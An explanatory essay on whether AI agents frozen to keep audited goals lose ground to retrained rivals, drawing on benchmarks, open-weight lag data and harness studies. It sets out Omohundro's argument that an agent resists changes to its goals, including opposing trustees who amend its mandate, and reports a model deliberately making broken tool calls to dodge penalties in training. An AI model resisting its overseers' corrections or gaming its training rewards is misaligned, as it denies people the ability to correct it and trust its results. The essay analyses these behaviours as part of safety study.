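# Whether AI agents frozen to preserve their goals lose out to rivals that keep retraining

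## What is a frozen AI agent, and why would anyone keep one unchanged?

A frozen AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal and that its owners deliberately leave unchanged after checking it, so that the goal stays what it was at the check. The idea comes up in AI safety research, where researchers worry that a system that passed inspection may later turn into one that would have failed, and in older arguments about whether any set of values can last. The obvious drawback is that other developers keep improving their systems by retraining them, so the frozen one may fall behind. How much its owners lose depends on which parts of the agent they keep fixed and what they wanted from it.

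Suppose a $100 million endowment must, under its deed, use its income to keep one region's public libraries open and free. The founders have an AI agent run it day to day. The agent picks investments, reads the libraries' applications and pays out about $4 million a year, and a board of human trustees can overrule it. Before it starts work, auditors spend months testing whether it puts the libraries first, for example whether it would underfund a small branch to improve the fund's returns. Once the auditors are satisfied, the founders must decide whether to let anyone change the agent.

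### What exactly stays fixed

The core of such an agent is a neural network. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer for general readers, describes the network as a mass of connected units, where each connection has a number, called its weight, that controls how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random, and training gradually adjusts them until the network responds usefully to its input. Whatever a language model has learned is therefore in its weights, including any tendency to put libraries first. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) distinguishes training from later use, when the model meets new input but normally learns nothing lasting from it.

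A model's weights need a program to feed them text, carry out the actions they produce and keep records. That program, along with the instructions, tools and memory it runs, is the harness, which makes the model an agent. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses that run models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.5. The same model can do better or worse in a different harness, so testers often measure the two together, as in the coding results that *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports.

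The founders could freeze four things separately. The first is the written goal, meaning the deed and any instructions that restate it. The second is the weights, which determine how the agent reads the deed and what it then does. The founders could also close the agent's memory, which holds notes on past grants and mistakes, to new entries, or fix its set of tools, such as the market data feed and the payment system. "Frozen model" usually refers to the weights alone, and a "frozen agent" here is also one with fixed weights, whether or not the other three change.

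There is a good reason to single out the weights. Freezing the deed achieves little if a retrained network reads the same words differently. Changes to the weights are also much harder to repair than changes to the memory. If an agent retrieves a harmful document, somebody can delete the document, whereas nobody knows how to cut a harmful pattern reliably out of the weights, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out. An owner can of course go back to a saved copy of the old weights, but that throws away everything the agent has learned since. (Fixed weights do not rule out goal drift altogether, because notes and instructions steer behaviour too.)

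### The owner's reason and the agent's reason

The founders freeze the agent because an audit is evidence only about the system that the auditors examined. Developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that the evaluation remains valid only because users get the same model that evaluators tested. A model that keeps learning from its users drifts away from the tested version, even if nobody attacks it. Suppose a coding assistant refuses some requests, and the users who push back mostly turn out to have honest purposes. A model that learns from user satisfaction will refuse a little less each week, until the original tests of its refusals no longer describe its behavior. Similarly, library directors are pleased when the library agent approves their applications, so an agent that learned from their reactions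 would approve more and more of them, and might eventually spend the capital.

For a commercial operator, keeping a model's certification can matter more than the price of computing. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies "loss of certification" as the main drawback of learning after release. A released model accumulates benchmark reports, integration tests, reviews by people who tried to make it misbehave and, increasingly, outside approvals, all of which refer to one exact set of weights. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning while the file its developer shipped stays the same. The existing records would then still match the file, but an auditor who cares about behaviour would still want to test the agent again.

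Freezing also preserves any flaws the auditors missed. If they overlooked a problem in how the library agent treats rural branches, that problem will remain for as long as the agent is frozen.

An agent with a goal has its own reason to avoid changes to that goal. Omohundro made the classic argument for this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where a "drive" is a tendency that advanced AI systems will have unless their designers counteract it. He supposes that the agent has a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are, and chooses whichever action it expects to score best. Changing the utility function is itself an action, and the agent has to judge it by the function it has now. After the change, its future self would work for something else, which is nearly always a loss by its present standards. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagines an agent that loves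 books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. In a milder example from Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess robot would resist being made to care about checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Similarly, the library agent has a reason to oppose a trustee who wants to add sports grounds to the deed. Later writers call this motive goal-content integrity.

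This argument doesn't require an AI system to feel attached to anything. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) notes that words such as "goals" and "fears" can be metaphors for what a system's behaviour tends to bring about. Omohundro lists three exceptions to the argument. An agent might have a strange utility function that refers to its own stored contents. It might delete parts of the function that it never expects to need, to save space. Or it might add a desire for revenge even when taking it would harm the agent, and show this to its opponents to make its threats credible. He regards the first two as unlikely in practice. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, needs only an opponent who can see the change.

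Omohundro also holds that the same agents will be strongly motivated to improve themselves, because a better algorithm would benefit them for the whole of their future, so none of this is an argument for freezing. He doubts that anyone could stop them, since an agent that could not change its own code might build another agent to do the work. He expects careful change, in which the agent studies itself and makes its goals explicit before it alters anything. If the library agent could become a better investor and keep its purpose, the upgrade would serve its goal. Freezing makes sense when nobody, including the agent, can tell which changes would preserve the goal, and whether a reliable test for that is possible remains an open problem.

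### What error correction can preserve

Keeping a file intact for a very long time is the easy part. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) describes how reliable digital storage can be. The simplest method is to keep several copies and use the majority value for each bit. If each copy gets a particular bit wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, a majority of three copies is wrong with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. When *p* is one in a thousand, that is about three in a million, and with five copies it falls to about one in a hundred million. The chance of error shrinks exponentially as copies are added, and more sophisticated error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with far less extra storage.

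Computation can be protected in the same way. The operator runs each step on several machines and passes on the most common answer. A job of *w* operations then grows to roughly *w* log *w* operations, which is manageable even for enormous jobs. The method requires digital data and independent errors. A meteor strike would damage every copy in a building at once, so some copies have to be kept elsewhere. With those precautions, the founders could expect the library agent's weights to last longer than the libraries themselves.

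Error correction guarantees that an agent's data is stored and its program executed correctly, but the agent's goals can still change through learning. An agent in the real world has to learn new facts and revise its rules of thumb, and these changes come from processing data correctly. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, the danger depends on how the agent holds its goals. If they sit in a separate component, like a utility function written in code, the agent can learn without changing them. In humans, though, values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. If an AI system is built that way too, nobody can be confident that new learning will never shift its values.

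Current language models look more like the second case. Developers train safe behaviour into the same weights that encode everything else, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative finds no separation between "safety weights" and "capability weights". Robin Hanson, whom Tomasik quotes in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, thinks it may be possible to build competitive AI systems whose values are small, modular and insulated from the rest of the system, but that any part encoding values gets harder to isolate as systems become larger and more complex.

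Another difficulty is that goals are made of concepts, which can change as an agent learns. The deed refers to a "public library". If the agent learns that most people now borrow books through a national online service, its idea of a library may shift, and its goal with it, even though the deed's wording is the same. Freezing prevents this, but the agent then applies an old concept to a world it no longer fits, and may keep paying to heat buildings that nobody visits. I think the main dilemma of freezing is that the guarantee is perfect only for an agent that does not learn, and such an agent gets worse at serving the goal it has preserved.

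*AGI and Lock-in* offers several ways to soften it. An institution could regularly return its AI systems to a tested state, start a fresh copy of the original for any high-stakes decision, or have less experienced systems supervise those that have learned a lot. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that constant resets would ruin competence, but they still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift. Their argument relies on the institution being dominant, with uncontested military and economic power that can stop rivals from overtaking it. Such an institution can tolerate slow and wasteful safeguards, and could even halt technological progress if new situations threatened its values. The library endowment has no such power and has to invest in markets where other people's agents keep improving.

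### How rivals change in practice

Most of those other agents do not learn continuously either. Companies fix a model's weights at release and leave them unchanged until the next version. In December 2025 Wilf-Townsend found that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, still describe language models as largely static after deployment, with knowledge that goes stale after a cutoff date. They say developers do not simply keep training because repeating the original training on a larger dataset is too expensive to do often, and smaller successive updates tend to cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones.

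An updated rival is therefore usually a line of models, each frozen while in service. SpaceXAI gave Grok 4.6 a longer training phase than Grok 4.5, with new data and an improved training method, according to Business Today's *SpaceXAI debuts Grok 4.6*. EconoTimes reported in *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) that Grok 4.8 was in training by November 2026. The library agent differs from these models in that its owners intend never to replace it.

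The clearest exception is Cursor, a company that sells a coding assistant. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains its Composer model on live use. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the model's weights, tests the result and ships it, as often as every five hours. In one comparison, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by about 3%. The model also learned some unwanted behaviour. At one stage it deliberately made broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training system discarded those cases instead of penalising them. Cursor then corrected the rewards. Each version still stays fixed while people use it, so this is a very fast release cycle, with much less time for inspection.

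Research is moving towards models that learn continually. The method in *Language Models Need Sleep* gives a model periodic offline phases in which it moves recent information into newly activated weights and then practises on data it has generated itself. Google publicised the work on 27 October 2026, and Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* treats it as a design not yet used in Google's products. In November a model with 27 billion weights rewrote some of its own weights without training, and its accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) adds that the researchers want a person to approve every model made this way. The same article describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics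 test from 7.9% to 48.1%. That experiment measured mathematical skill, not goals, but it gives reason not to assume that a nearly unchanged network will behave in nearly the same way.

### Capability, relevance and influence

"Falling behind" can mean three things for the library agent. One concerns its capability, or what it can do, such as valuing a bond, spotting a fraudulent invoice or judging which branch needs a new roof. Its basic skills stay the same because its weights are fixed. But it has no information about a tax rule introduced after its training unless the harness supplies it, and its skills are less useful when the traders on the other side of a deal have better agents.

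A frozen agent is relevant if anyone still uses it or pays attention to it. It could lose relevance without becoming less capable if, for example, the trustees started asking a newer system for advice and stopped reading the old agent's recommendations.

Influence is how much outcomes depend on the agent's goals. In this example, it is how far the region's libraries stay open and free because the agent aims at that. If the deed gives the agent sole authority over payments, it can have a lot of influence even as a mediocre investor. If the trustees consult it every day but only for bookkeeping, it has relevance but hardly any influence. Influence can also shrink while the agent does its job as well as ever. Suppose the region's libraries cost $10 million a year to run and the endowment pays $4 million, or 40%. If costs rise to $40 million and the payments stay the same, the share drops to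 10%.

The goal can keep its influence after the agent is gone if a successor takes over with the same purpose. Founders who care about libraries rather than one particular set of weights might gladly accept a replacement if they could verify how closely its goals match the old agent's. A library agent would also face some threats to its influence that have little to do with anyone's capability. For example, Paul Christiano, in a passage that Tomasik quotes, expected that a large, long-lived investment fund would probably be "dismantled for the good of the people alive today".

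## How quickly do updated rivals pull ahead of an agent that stays the same?

A frozen agent falls behind because the world changes and its rivals improve. Its knowledge is already out of date by the time it is released. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with knowledge that ended in June, about five months earlier, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A harness can supply newer facts, but it doesn't make the agent more skilled at using them, and rivals have gained most in skill.

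### Freelance projects and task lengths

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the new model at 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.9%. If the leading agent of October 2025 had been frozen, it would still succeed on 2.5% of projects, but it would have dropped from first place to fifth at best.

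Fable 5.1's successor more than doubled its score on the index just ten weeks after Fable 5.1 was released. Some of the rise in scores since 2025 may come from better harnesses, since the index tests whole agents. The top-scoring agent still fails on most projects.

The other widely used measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. It measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works.

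Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a horizon of three hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February. GPT-5.2, released in December, had a horizon of about six hours. A GPT-5 agent frozen at launch would therefore have fallen from first place to third or lower in six months, with a quarter of the leader's horizon. The twelve-hour figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

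*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements, adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. When METR staff asked them to design new evaluations, the staff found none of the designs useful. The library agent's work includes both kinds of task. A program can check whether the accounts balance, but deciding whether a rural branch deserves a new roof more than a city branch deserves longer hours takes judgment. A frozen agent probably loses ground more slowly on decisions of that kind.

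Other evidence from workplaces supports the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the length of real tasks that AI could do at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the trend implied. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work from Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the test, and none met its standard for an employee. These findings count against the idea that late-2026 models can replace staff wholesale. They give less support to the idea that newer models bring little practical benefit, given the results on the Remote Labor Index.

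METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared people randomly assigned to work with either Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out about four months later. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took roughly 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on one task, but the model was the only planned difference between the groups.

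### Whether the pace is rising

The owner of a frozen agent also needs to know whether rivals will keep improving at the current rate. In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure that may help, the loss of its base models. A base model is a network that has learned to predict text but has not yet had further training to follow instructions or reason at length. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is

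*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the fragment of text that actually came next, and *N* is the number of fragments. A lower loss means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct fragment, and 0.76 to 47%.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A frozen agent doesn't necessarily fall behind seven times as fast as a result, because rivals can improve a lot while the loss stays nearly the same. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, on Lee's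 figures, the time horizon rose about ninetyfold, from four minutes to about six hours. An owner who had frozen GPT-4 and watched only the loss would have seen almost no gap. Most of that progress in time horizon came from training after the base model was finished.

A model's loss may be more useful as a warning of new abilities. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that its models started producing groundbreaking mathematics when their loss reached about 0.76, a threshold nobody had predicted. If abilities arrive this suddenly, a frozen agent could keep up fairly well for a while, then lose a whole category of work when a rival releases one new version.

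People disagree about why the loss fell so fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had neglected this stage of training for two years, so a backlog of ordinary research produced its gains all at once. OpenAI also gives most of the credit to long-term research and computing investments, and less to automation. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), however, a METR study of Anthropic concluded that development there was going roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

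If AI keeps shortening the time it takes to build better AI, a frozen agent will fall behind faster every year. nostalgebraist (2024 onwards), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that this is happening, because OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have had a single speed-up of about two times, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Both could have come from training models to reason. The earlier one also appears in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, where the best score on a broad index of abilities rises almost twice as fast after April 2024. The public data fit two separate jumps at least as well as a continuing feedback loop. Either way, the owner of a frozen agent has little reason to expect a return to the slower pace of 2023.

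### Downloaded models as a natural experiment

Providers can withdraw a model that runs on their own servers, but anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep them unchanged indefinitely. Every released set of weights is therefore a frozen model, and researchers can track how it fares for years.

Comparing old and new models requires a test that works for both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that most AI tests become too easy within years or even months, and combines many tests into one scale. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, does something similar in its Progress Index, using a method called item response theory. In the simplest version, each model has an ability *a*, each question has a difficulty *d*, and the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*a*−*d*))). Two models can then be compared even if they answered different questions, as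 long as enough other models' answers link those questions.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used this index to measure how long after a proprietary model each open model reached the same score. The lag at release was usually two to six months. On 3 December 2026 the leading proprietary model, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

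Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Twenty-nine days later it had grown to 93 days, because neither the model's score nor the date on which someone else first reached that score had changed. The familiar statement that open models are a few months behind describes developers who keep releasing new ones, not someone who keeps using one downloaded model.

When the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was released on 20 January 2025, it was the strongest open model and, on Raschka's measure, 130 days behind the proprietary frontier. By 3 December 2026, 682 days later, the same weights were 812 days behind, or more than two years. Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo had overtaken R1, so it ranked fourth at best among open models. Counting Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 as well, it was seventh at best.

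Even that may make R1 look better than it was. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's fortune. An owner who froze R1 would have preserved a model from just before models of its kind became useful. Cloutier and colleagues also warn that every benchmark is tied to the era it was designed in, so a single scale across several years will be rough.

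Figures from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, allow a direct comparison between freezing and updating. In Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026), Mozilla's technology chief gives the best closed model of spring 2026 a score of 60 and the best open one 54, while the leading open model a year earlier scored 22. Someone who moved to each new open model would have been 6 points behind the leader, and someone who kept the old one would have been 38 behind. (The article doesn't specify the version of the test, so the exact difference may be off.)

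Owners who run a frozen agent on their own hardware can start out further behind. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, close to Epoch AI's estimate of four, but that gap is for models on rented servers. The best open model that fits on a single server scored about 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scored about 23 below. Kimi K3 takes up roughly 1.56 terabytes, so a library endowment that insisted on keeping its frozen agent on its own machine would probably have to use a smaller model and start out behind.

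### Chess and the approach to perfect play

Chess provides a longer and cleaner series, because anyone can still play old versions of the free chess program Stockfish against new ones. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player who is *D* points stronger can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a point. When Stockfish 17 came out in September 2024, its developers reported a gain of up to 46 points over its predecessor. With a 46-point gap, the older version would still be expected to score about 43%. If five such gains added up, its expected score would fall to 21%.

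These gaps depend heavily on how the testers set up the games. The best engines draw almost every game from normal opening positions, so the developers start from lopsided positions and have each engine play both sides. Suppose the newer engine wins four of every five games that do not end in a draw. If 60% of games are draws, it scores 62% overall, a lead of 85 Elo points. If 95% are draws, it scores 51.5% and leads by 10 points. The newer engine wins the same share of decisive games in both cases, but the second case has far fewer of them because the older engine rarely makes a mistake bad enough to lose.

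In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. A frozen program that plays perfectly will therefore never lose, whatever its rivals learn, as long as the rules stay the same. An investment fund lacks this protection because the rules of investing can change and no strategy guarantees that the fund will at least match its rivals.

### When a gap matters

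Much useful work has a ceiling of this kind. Once the library agent pays the right amount to the right branch on the right day, a smarter agent can't do the job any better. In a rough version of METR's curve, the odds of success on a task equal the agent's time horizon divided by the length of the task. A frozen agent with a 12-hour horizon then completes 92% of one-hour tasks, and a rival with a 96-hour horizon completes 99%. On 48-hour tasks, the frozen agent completes 20% and the rival 67%. Although its horizon is eight times as long, the rival gains little on short tasks because the frozen agent already completes most of them.

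Whether 92% is good enough depends on how much harm a failure does. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that users need more reliability when mistakes are expensive or hard to spot. The frozen agent will fail about eight times as often as its rival. A clerk who checks every payment would need only a little time to fix these failures, but if nobody checks, some branches will not get their money.

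The research firm RedMonk thinks that for many buyers the important question is whether a model is good enough. As @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) reports, RedMonk uses the leading closed models of November 2025 as a rough threshold for this, and finds that open models reached it between April and July 2026. By this standard, an owner who froze an open model in 2025 would have kept one that fell short, whereas an open model frozen in late 2026 might do the same routine work for years. Buyers may raise their standards, though, as they get used to better models.

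Competition takes this choice away from the owner, because the result depends on the difference between agents. Economists often model a contest by giving the weaker side a share of 1/(1 + *r*^*k*), where *r* is the ratio of the two sides' strengths and *k* is how strongly the prize depends on strength. When *k* is close to zero the sides share almost equally. When *k* is large, the stronger side takes nearly everything. If two agents start out equal and the rival's strength then doubles every *T* months, *r* after *t* months is 2^(*t*/*T*). The frozen agent's share after one year is then:

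| Rival's doubling time | Rival's strength after a year | Share if strength barely counts (*k* = 0.1) | Share if it counts in proportion (*k* = 1) | Share if the best takes nearly all (*k* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 44% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 4 months | 8 times | 45% | 11% | 0.2% |
| 5.5 months | 4.5 times | 46% | 18% | 1% |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 47% | 23% | 3% |

The doubling times are estimates for METR's time horizon. The shortest matches the tenfold yearly growth in the title of the LessWrong discussion. Four months is the rate Newsroom America gives for METR's earlier plot, 5.5 months is Mozilla's figure for closed models, and seven months is METR's original estimate from March 2025. The shares are only illustrative, because an agent that can do tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as strong in a contest. But they show that, over the first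 year, the kind of contest matters more than the exact doubling time. The fastest rival takes only six percentage points from the frozen agent's half when *k* = 0.1, while even the slowest takes nearly everything when *k* = 3.

The doubling time matters more as the years go by. If each agent's share is proportional to its strength, the frozen agent's share falls to 1.5% after two years when rivals double in strength every four months, and to 8.5% when they double every seven.

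Paying out approved grants involves almost no competition, so the library agent could do it for a long time. Bond trading is highly competitive because the first trader to notice an underpriced bond buys it, and the price rises before others can buy. The library agent might spot as many underpriced bonds as it did when the auditors approved it and still lose them all to faster rivals.

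## Can a frozen agent keep up through better tools, memory and instructions?

The founders of the library endowment can leave the agent's weights alone and still improve its tools, memory and instructions. On routine work, this can greatly raise an agent's success rate. But rivals can do the same, and an agent whose notes and instructions keep changing may not keep the goal that the auditors approved.

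### How an agent improves without retraining

The simplest improvement is retrieval. Suppose the library agent has to apply a tax rule that is newer than its training. The harness searches a collection of documents and copies the relevant passage into the text the model reads. The model can then read the new rule while it works, even though its weights still hold the old one.

Memory does the same with the agent's own records. After each round of grants, the harness stores notes on what happened, and it later retrieves the notes from cases similar to the current one. If a procedure keeps working, the agent can save it as a skill, a set of written steps or a short program that it loads for similar tasks.

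The harness can also use more computation on each task by letting the model reason for longer or try several times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is 83% for five attempts when *p* is 30%. Somebody then has to recognise the good attempt, which is hard when the task calls for judgment. More computation doesn't always help. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a public test on which one model scored 57.8% in one harness and 52.1% in another that took in 65 times as much text.

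Finally, a language model can rewrite the harness itself. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair (*f*, *H*ₜ), where *f* is the fixed model and *H*ₜ is the harness after *t* rounds of edits. In each round, the agent attempts a batch of tasks, a language model reads its records and proposes edits, and the agent starts the next round with the edited harness.

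The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this idea to a coding agent's own code. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, has one of them propose a change to itself, and tests the new version on programming problems. Its success rate on SWE-bench, a test built from real software faults, rose from 20% to 50% with the model's weights fixed. GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues published the same year, rewrites instructions. A language model reads the failed attempts, describes in words what went wrong and drafts a new version. GEPA keeps any draft that does best on at least one example, so an idea that helps in only a few cases survives. (The general point is older. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the cheap improvements they surveyed, some of which did adjust the weights, were worth more than a fivefold increase in training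 computation.)

These gains don't always carry over from one model to another. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports that a harness GEPA had tuned with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's score on a test of general assistants only from 30.0% to 31.4%. That comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, which reached 35.6%.

### What a better harness can and cannot add

*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on work much like the library agent's, including auditing attendance records and approving budget requests. Across seven such tasks, a small open model, Gemma 4, averaged 31.4% in a generic harness and 80.2% in harnesses adapted to each task. The much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 89.7% in the generic harness, at about 24 times the cost. On budget approval, the small model rose from 75.0% to 98.3%, slightly overtaking the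 large one. The adapted harness gave it a step-by-step plan and fewer tools, and blocked it from sending the same message twice.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the small model's harnesses, so an owner who copied this method would need help from a stronger model, though that help may be unnecessary. When Lin and colleagues had seven models write harness updates for the same agents, the average gains differed by at most 3.1 percentage points on any test, and updates from the small Qwen3.5-9B helped about as much as those from Claude Opus 4.6. But Yang and colleagues got worse harnesses when they switched to a cheaper model to write them, so an owner can't assume that a frozen agent will write its own harness as well as a stronger model would.

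Adapting the harness works best when the work is repetitive. As Yang and colleagues made two of their tasks more varied, the average result with adapted harnesses fell from 89.1% to 68.0%. A harness can spell out the steps for paying approved grants because they are the same every month, but investment decisions vary far more.

A harness also can't supply reasoning that the model lacks. In *WHALE* (2026), a search for better harness code raised a model's accuracy at finding documents from 26.9% to 60.6%, while changing its weights helped only modestly. On mathematics, the harness search reached 0.4% accuracy, while changing the weights reached 15.4%. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compares GPT-OSS-20B in an optimised harness with the larger GPT-OSS-120B. On LawBench, a test of legal tasks, the small model led by 16 points with one attempt per question. With 64 attempts per question, the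 small model solved 56% of questions at least once and the large one solved 60%. The harness seems mostly to have made the small model more reliable on questions it could already sometimes answer.

### Whether rivals gain less from the same tools

A better harness narrows the gap only if it helps the frozen agent more than it helps the rivals. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects public SWE-bench results that let us compare an old model directly with its successor. The first harness below is minimal, and the other three are more elaborate. The leaderboard lists the last only as "Tools".

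| Harness | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Newer model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 52.8% | 64.9% | 12.1 points |
| SWE-agent | 62.4% | 69.0% | 6.6 points |
| OpenHands | 66.4% | 70.4% | 4.0 points |
| Tools | 63.2% | 72.4% | 9.2 points |

The older model scored 66.4% with OpenHands, beating the newer model's 64.9% with the minimal harness. When both used OpenHands, the newer model led by 4 points instead of 12. The older model scored below 64.9% in the other two harnesses. An owner who froze Claude 3.7 Sonnet could therefore have made up for one generation of progress, but only against a rival who neglected the harness. These results come from leaderboard entries, not a controlled experiment.

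Hu and colleagues also ran ten open models, each in the minimal harness and in OpenCode, a full coding product. On software repairs, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 points for Qwen3-Max to 2.7 for the newer Qwen3.7-Max, so the older model again gained more from it. The pattern reversed when the task was to write a whole program from scratch, and only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode. DeepSeek-R1, the open model from January 2025, gained little from OpenCode even on repairs. It made about 8 tool calls per task, compared with 70 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

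Lin and colleagues found that models of middling ability often gain most from automatic updates to their harness. On software repairs, the updates added up to 4.4 points for the weak Qwen3-32B, 19.3 for the stronger Qwen3-235B and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus already solved 74% of the tasks, so it had less room to improve. Qwen3-32B had plenty of room, but in a separate test of skills it loaded any of the available skills in only 25% of its runs, compared with about 96% for the strongest models. When it did load one, it followed the steps less and less as the task went on.

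The updates didn't change the ranking. Even when the weakest of three agents had its best updates and the strongest had its worst, the strongest led by 18.6 to 35.2 points on every test. The models in this experiment differ in strength, not specifically in age. A frozen agent doesn't get weaker, but people will write new skills with newer models in mind. As those skills get longer and harder to follow, the frozen agent may come to resemble Qwen3-32B.

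Other studies only partly support the finding that strong models gain less from a better harness. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) reports a method that improved Claude Haiku 4.5 more than Claude Opus 4.6. In *Task-CoEvolve* (2026), ten rounds of search found nothing that improved DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which stayed at 70.8%. Yet in the 432 runs of *It's Not the Capability* (2026), a leading reasoning model did better in a strict harness, while a model with 2 billion weights was about equally stable in all the harnesses. The match between model and harness can also matter more than either alone. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Claude beat GPT on a set of command-line tasks in one harness but lost by as much as 30 points in three others.

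Much of this disagreement probably comes from what the researchers changed. Swapping one general-purpose harness for another often does little. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of accounting work, it changed eight models' scores by 1.2 points on average. *What Does a Harness Buy?* found that most differences on its larger set of tasks were within 5 points. But building a harness around one repetitive job can add 50 points or more for a weak model. The library agent could keep up on grant payments this way, since a rival that already gets almost every payment right has little left to gain.

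On harder work, rivals can also train the model for the new harness, which freezing rules out. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, 2026) treats performance as a ceiling, set by what the harness makes possible, minus a mismatch, the loss from the model using the harness badly. Training reduces the mismatch. In Mu's experiments, some new harnesses raised the ceiling but gave worse results with the existing model. All of these beat the original agent after further training, but the owner of a frozen agent would have had to reject them.

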